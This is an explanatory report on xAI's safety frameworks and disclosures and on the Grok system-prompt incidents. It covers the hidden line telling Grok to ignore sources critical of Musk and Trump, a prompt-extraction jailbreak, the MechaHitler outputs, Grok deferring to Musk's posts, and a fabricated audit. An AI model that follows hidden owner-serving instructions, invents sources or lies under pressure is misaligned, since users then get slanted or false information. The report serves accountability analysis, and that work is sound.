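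When xAI launched Grok 4 in July, it again published no safety results. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune asked xAI whether a card for Grok 4 existed or was coming, but xAI did not answer.

In a LessWrong discussion of Grok 4, one commenter called most companies' safety frameworks powerless and some of them propaganda, and said he would rather judge a company by the regulation it lobbied for. A critic of xAI replied that a company that says nothing about why its best model is safe probably lacks either the staff or the will to find out. The commenter agreed that xAI should at least have met the deadline it promised. Frameworks may be poor protection, but a missed deadline is easy to verify and bears on how far to trust a company's other promises.

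xAI dated its finished framework 20 August 2025. With it came a card for Grok 4, which Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work, called the company's first in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He thought the framework did very little to reduce risk. His main target was the rule that xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK. The placeholder from February had become the standard.

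Stein-Perlman argued that MASK tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it pursues its own aims. A model pursuing its own aims might behave well in any test it recognised. He thought the 50% limit on lying was far too lenient. Grok 2 had lied in 63% of cases and been honest in 14%, with evasions and other responses making up the rest. Since evasions do not count as lies, a model that lied 49% of the time and evaded the rest of the questions would pass without ever being honest. He also did not believe xAI's claim that its security could already keep a motivated criminal group from stealing the model, and he suggested that an outside auditor check it.

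Mowshowitz quoted these objections at length in *AI #132 Part 2* and called the use of MASK "deeply, profoundly unserious". He thought the framework read like box-ticking by people who did not intend to look for problems. He had been much less harsh about the draft in February. He did not object to the 50% figure then, when it was only an example, and he gave xAI credit for admitting what it had not worked out, though it had not worked out much more six months later.

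xAI seems never to have published a card for Grok 3. If the Grok 4 card was the company's first, Grok 3 had gone six months without one by then. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), a Stanford team still graded xAI on Grok 3 in December 2025 and had to compile the company's report itself. In the resulting *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), xAI scored zero for basic information about the model. OpenAI and Google also scored zero there, though they do publish cards, so the score is weak evidence of whether a card existed.

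### Disclosure rules in 2026

In February 2025 all of this was voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required much of it from developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outside evaluators played in it, though the act does not require them to use outside evaluators. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

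Both estimates of Grok 3's training put it above the threshold. A beta label would probably not have exempted it, because the act exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and xAI was selling subscriptions.

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. Most of the paperwork goes to the European Commission rather than the public. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grok 3 and other models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

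xAI has adapted its documents to these laws. xAI dated a new version of the framework 31 December 2025, the day before the California act took effect, and adopted the act's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the first draft had started at 100 deaths. xAI issued another version on 30 June 2026, with references to the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

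Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had nonetheless dropped from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index and received a failing grade. Anthropic came first with only a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous.

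## The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI disclosed little about how it had tested Grok 3, but users could get the model to print its system prompt. Pliny the Liberator extracted a copy dated 18 February, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Go Grok Yourself*. It listed some tools for searching the web and X, gave the date, and ended with an order never to reveal any of this. It didn't mention politics, Musk or Trump. By the following weekend it did.

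### Musk's screenshot and the model users got

On Sunday 16 February, the day before the launch, Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called The Information, a technology news site, "garbage" and praised X as the place for unfiltered news. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, when NBC News repeated the question, the chatbot kept describing The Information as a well-regarded outlet known for in-depth reporting.

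This is almost certainly the answer Mowshowitz discussed in his first review. He wrote that the real Grok 3 handled the question reasonably, so Musk was misaligned rather than the model. It bothered him that Musk thought a slanted answer was worth showing off, and he asked, "What happens when his engineers stop ignoring him on this?"

In its first week, Grok 3 was often harsh about Musk. The original report of 22 February in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes answers that named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation and listed Trump, Musk and Putin as threats to the United States. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and some defended Musk and Trump. Fortune (2025) had already reported in January that an earlier Grok criticised Musk's character and politics, and that two months before the report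 it had named him as one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X.

Mowshowitz was amused, and also relieved, because he had worried that Musk would tilt the model and that he wouldn't know when to trust it. But he counted the result as a clear alignment failure by Musk's own standard. In his view, Musk had founded xAI to build an AI that was not "woke", a hostile word for left-wing views on social issues, and the company had released a woke one.

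Some of Grok's anti-Musk answers were worthless as evidence. The journalist Isaac Saul asked it to check Musk's last 1,000 posts and reported that more than half were false or misleading. A reader of Mowshowitz's second review saw in the model's activity log that it had opened some unrelated articles but nothing on X, so Grok had probably invented the audit. This is more plausible given a CJR test in which researchers gave Grok 3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked where each came from. The model never declined to answer, but it was completely correct only five times, and 102 of its links led to error pages.

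### Two additions to the prompt

xAI first stepped in over a question about the death penalty. Users asked Grok 3 which living American deserved it, and the model named Trump. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that when The Verge asked who deserved it purely for their influence on public discourse and technology, the answer was Musk. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who had defended the benchmark charts, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, quotes the new line in the prompt. If a user asked who deserved to die, Grok was to reply that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice".

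In his second review, Mowshowitz described a line that was in the prompt on 21 February but not on the 20th, and blocked the exact question then going viral. He called it a band-aid because small changes to the question got around it. The date and description fit the death-penalty line.

Mowshowitz also thought it odd that xAI told Grok to hide its prompt but made little effort to protect the prompt. The company explained that without the instruction, Grok recited its prompt to people who hadn't asked. He replied that xAI could simply tell the model to discuss the guidelines only on request. The Grok 4 prompt extracted in July by Willison (2025, *Grok*) had a line much like the one Mowshowitz suggested.

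The other addition was far more serious. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and got it to show its instructions. One of them read, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat traced the screenshots to Wyatt Walls, an X user who posts about AI and law. Babuschkin confirmed the line that Sunday and said xAI had removed it. Without his confirmation, the screenshots would have been weak evidence, because a model can make up instructions when a user presses for them.

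The instruction hadn't worked properly. Reason (2025), quoting Business Insider, reported that Grok 3 still called Musk a "notable contender" for biggest disinformation spreader, while its visible chain of thought showed the instruction to ignore critical sources. When Al-Sibai tried the question after the removal, the instruction was gone and Grok again put Musk among the most significant spreaders, with caveats.

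### Babuschkin's explanation and Mowshowitz's reply

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) summarizes Babuschkin's posts on X. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. The employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI deliberately left its prompts readable. He argued that the system was working as it should, since users had spotted the problem and the company had fixed it.

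Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people really could change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's answers are hard to reconcile. According to The Decoder, he said the review before a larger update had missed the change. If so, at least one other person had a chance to stop it, and the story of an employee acting alone is incomplete.

Mowshowitz began by giving xAI "serious props" for admitting the change, reverting it quickly and making little effort to hide the prompt. The company could have denied everything. The credit is fair, and outsiders could check the facts behind it.

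Mowshowitz then borrowed a test from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. He asked readers to imagine an instruction in OpenAI's prompt not to criticise Joe Biden or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Would they have accepted that a former Google employee, new to the culture, had added it alone? The test checks for bias in readers, who ought to reach the same verdict whichever side the instruction protects, but it can't establish who was responsible at xAI.

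Musk had faced a similar test a year earlier, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and he attacked the company for "anti-civilizational programming". Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, recalled that Google paused the feature and apologised, and that a senior executive telephoned Musk. Musk posted about the call on 23 February 2024, a year to the day before Babuschkin's posts. He wrote that Google had promised immediate action and that "time will tell", which showed less trust than Babuschkin was asking for. The cases differ in that nobody had found an instruction in Gemini's prompt shielding Google's boss.

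Mowshowitz's best argument holds even if Babuschkin's account is entirely true. If a company lets someone who doesn't yet understand its values push a new prompt to millions of users, its procedures are flawed, and blaming the newcomer doesn't fix them.

Mowshowitz was guessing at why the employee did it. He thought the person had absorbed xAI's culture well, and suggested "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent", which means doing what you think the boss wants before he asks. Alternatively, Musk or another leader might have demanded an immediate fix when nobody knew a decent way to provide one. The first version is compatible with Babuschkin's statement that Musk wasn't involved, but the second may not be. Mowshowitz had no witness or document for either. He relied on Musk's reputation as a manager, and staff had seen from the screenshot of 16 February what sort of answer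 Musk liked. The only contrary evidence is the word of a co-founder with strong reason to protect Musk. The first version needs fewer assumptions, but the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, and Walls argued that suppressing criticism of Musk and the president might raise a First Amendment problem.

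### What a prompt line can and cannot change

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. A system prompt adds to the text the model reads without changing those parameters. The February line told Grok to discard certain sources when it searched, but the model had already learned from its training text what people say about Musk, and this could still appear in its answers. Mowshowitz argued that Grok's statements about Musk and Trump were part of a broader pattern in which the model judged individual facts and posts as if both men constantly spread misinformation, so blocking a few answers would not change the rest.

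People had several theories of how the model got that way. One was data poisoning, in which somebody plants text for a company to train on. Mowshowitz thought this was possible but very unlikely, because he saw no special cases where the model behaved strangely. He wrote that if anything had poisoned the data, it was the internet as a whole.

Mowshowitz therefore concluded that xAI had failed to overcome what a model learns from ordinary internet text. A reader objected that xAI had probably never tried. On this theory, Musk believed that rival companies had deliberately trained their models to be left-wing, told his staff to skip that step, and found that a model trained by standard methods leaned left anyway. The reader added that the web is full of answers from other companies' chatbots, which a new model also learns from. He admitted that he had no specific evidence, but his theory fits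 Musk's evident surprise at least as well as Mowshowitz's explanation does.

The reader also thought that making a model sound Republican would be trivially easy. But having it play a Republican for one conversation is much easier than making it consistently conservative in all of them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quoted in *No, Grok, No* in July 2025, is a better guide here. He wrote that a prompt can push a chatbot to the right, but that the result is "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Chatbots learn to sound like an authoritative source, and much of the authoritative text online, such as Wikipedia and news articles, is left-liberal. Changing a chatbot's politics properly takes something like thousands of carefully written example answers to touchy questions.

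Mowshowitz agreed that careful training could shift a model's politics within a reasonable range without making it less capable. But he thought xAI's aim was harder to achieve, because a model that retrieves news in real time will keep finding the same claims about Musk. If a claim is well supported, xAI can't easily stop the model from detecting that without damaging its judgement elsewhere.

A test in April partly supported Mowshowitz. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now declined to say who spread the most misinformation on X, even after rewording and follow-up questions. Yet Grok 3 still answered a closely related question as before, saying that Trump's rhetoric on Ukraine "risks legitimizing disinformation", much as Mowshowitz would have predicted. But the change was more than a superficial fix. xAI is unlikely to have retrained the outdated Grok 2 for this purpose, so it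 had probably found a more robust instruction or changed what the models retrieved.

The New York Times published a much larger test in September 2025. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. FlowingData (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* adds that a version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

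The neutral version supports Mowshowitz's claim that a prompt doesn't change the underlying model. He had described prompt lines as hiding a few particular answers, but the Times found that they could shift dozens at once, though not always in the direction xAI wanted.

### When the engineers stopped ignoring Musk

The Times analysis also nearly answered the question Mowshowitz had asked in February. In June 2025 Grok answered a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed the model to be politically incorrect, and when the Times put a similar question to that version, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Grok also named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to WBUR (2025), Musk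 said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite subject of his. In both cases Musk had posted what he wanted. These changes don't prove that he ordered the February line, but they make Mowshowitz's suspicion about how xAI worked look well founded.

Before that, in May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In an example from Fortune (2025), a user asked how often HBO had changed its name, and Grok answered correctly before moving on to South Africa. xAI again blamed an unauthorised modification and said that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes" (TechCentral, 2025). xAI therefore had a review process by then, but it failed to stop the same kind of change within three months of the first.

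This time xAI promised more checks and published its prompts. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* welcomed the publication but noted that observers were asking why one company had so many rogue employees.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent the worst incident. In early July, PolitiFact reported, the public instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July the Grok account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had experimented with the prompt and traced the behaviour to a few lines. These lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. In a thread full of hate speech, matching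 the tone meant producing more of it. The line about giving offence does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

Mowshowitz didn't believe that a prompt edit alone could have done this. He was sure that adding the politically incorrect line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no such effect, and he presumed that xAI had also retrained the model. He raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in a narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. But he reported that only the public account had gone wrong, and that Grok seemed normal in private chats. If both ran on the same model, this suggests that the prompt and the surrounding posts were responsible, which supports xAI's explanation. xAI has not published the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour the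 prompt explains.

Mowshowitz called the July outputs the third in a series of escalating incidents and wrote that three times "is enemy action". But he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, that Musk had not intended to create a Nazi chatbot and that the result did not serve his interests. He thought xAI had tried to force a quick change in the model's politics, when only slow, careful training would work.

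The same week, the newly released Grok 4 deferred to Musk, apparently without an instruction to do so. Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the prompt. He guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", it ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison. xAI confirmed his guess. Five months after an employee had used the prompt to bias Grok towards Musk, the company added a line to counteract such a bias, requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

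xAI also retreated from the openness that Babuschkin had offered as his main defence. In July Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on the $300-a-month plan, refused to show its system prompt, and noted that Babuschkin's post about leaving the prompts open had been deleted. Later in the year 404 Media found that Grok would rank Musk above every other human being at any task a user cared to name.

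By 2026, Grok's election picks leaned heavily Republican. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, so GPT's picks were slightly more one-sided. The researchers used the developer API and told the models not to hedge. The consumer apps refused to answer, though Parikh says in Dmytro Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026) that simple jailbreaks produced largely the same recommendations.

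The sources seem to have influenced Grok's answers more than its training did. Its searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30, and that the researchers saw extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some Grok requests. The February 2025 instruction also concerned sources, telling the model which ones to ignore. Mowshowitz wrote in July 2025 that whoever controls the sources controls the answer, though he acknowledged that perhaps nobody was choosing them.

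Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, shows a less partisan pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if written by a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but also for about half of the Democrats. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further left than Wikipedia's, and the most conservative politicians' were further right. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra tilt, which is hard to reconcile with an order to favour Musk's allies.
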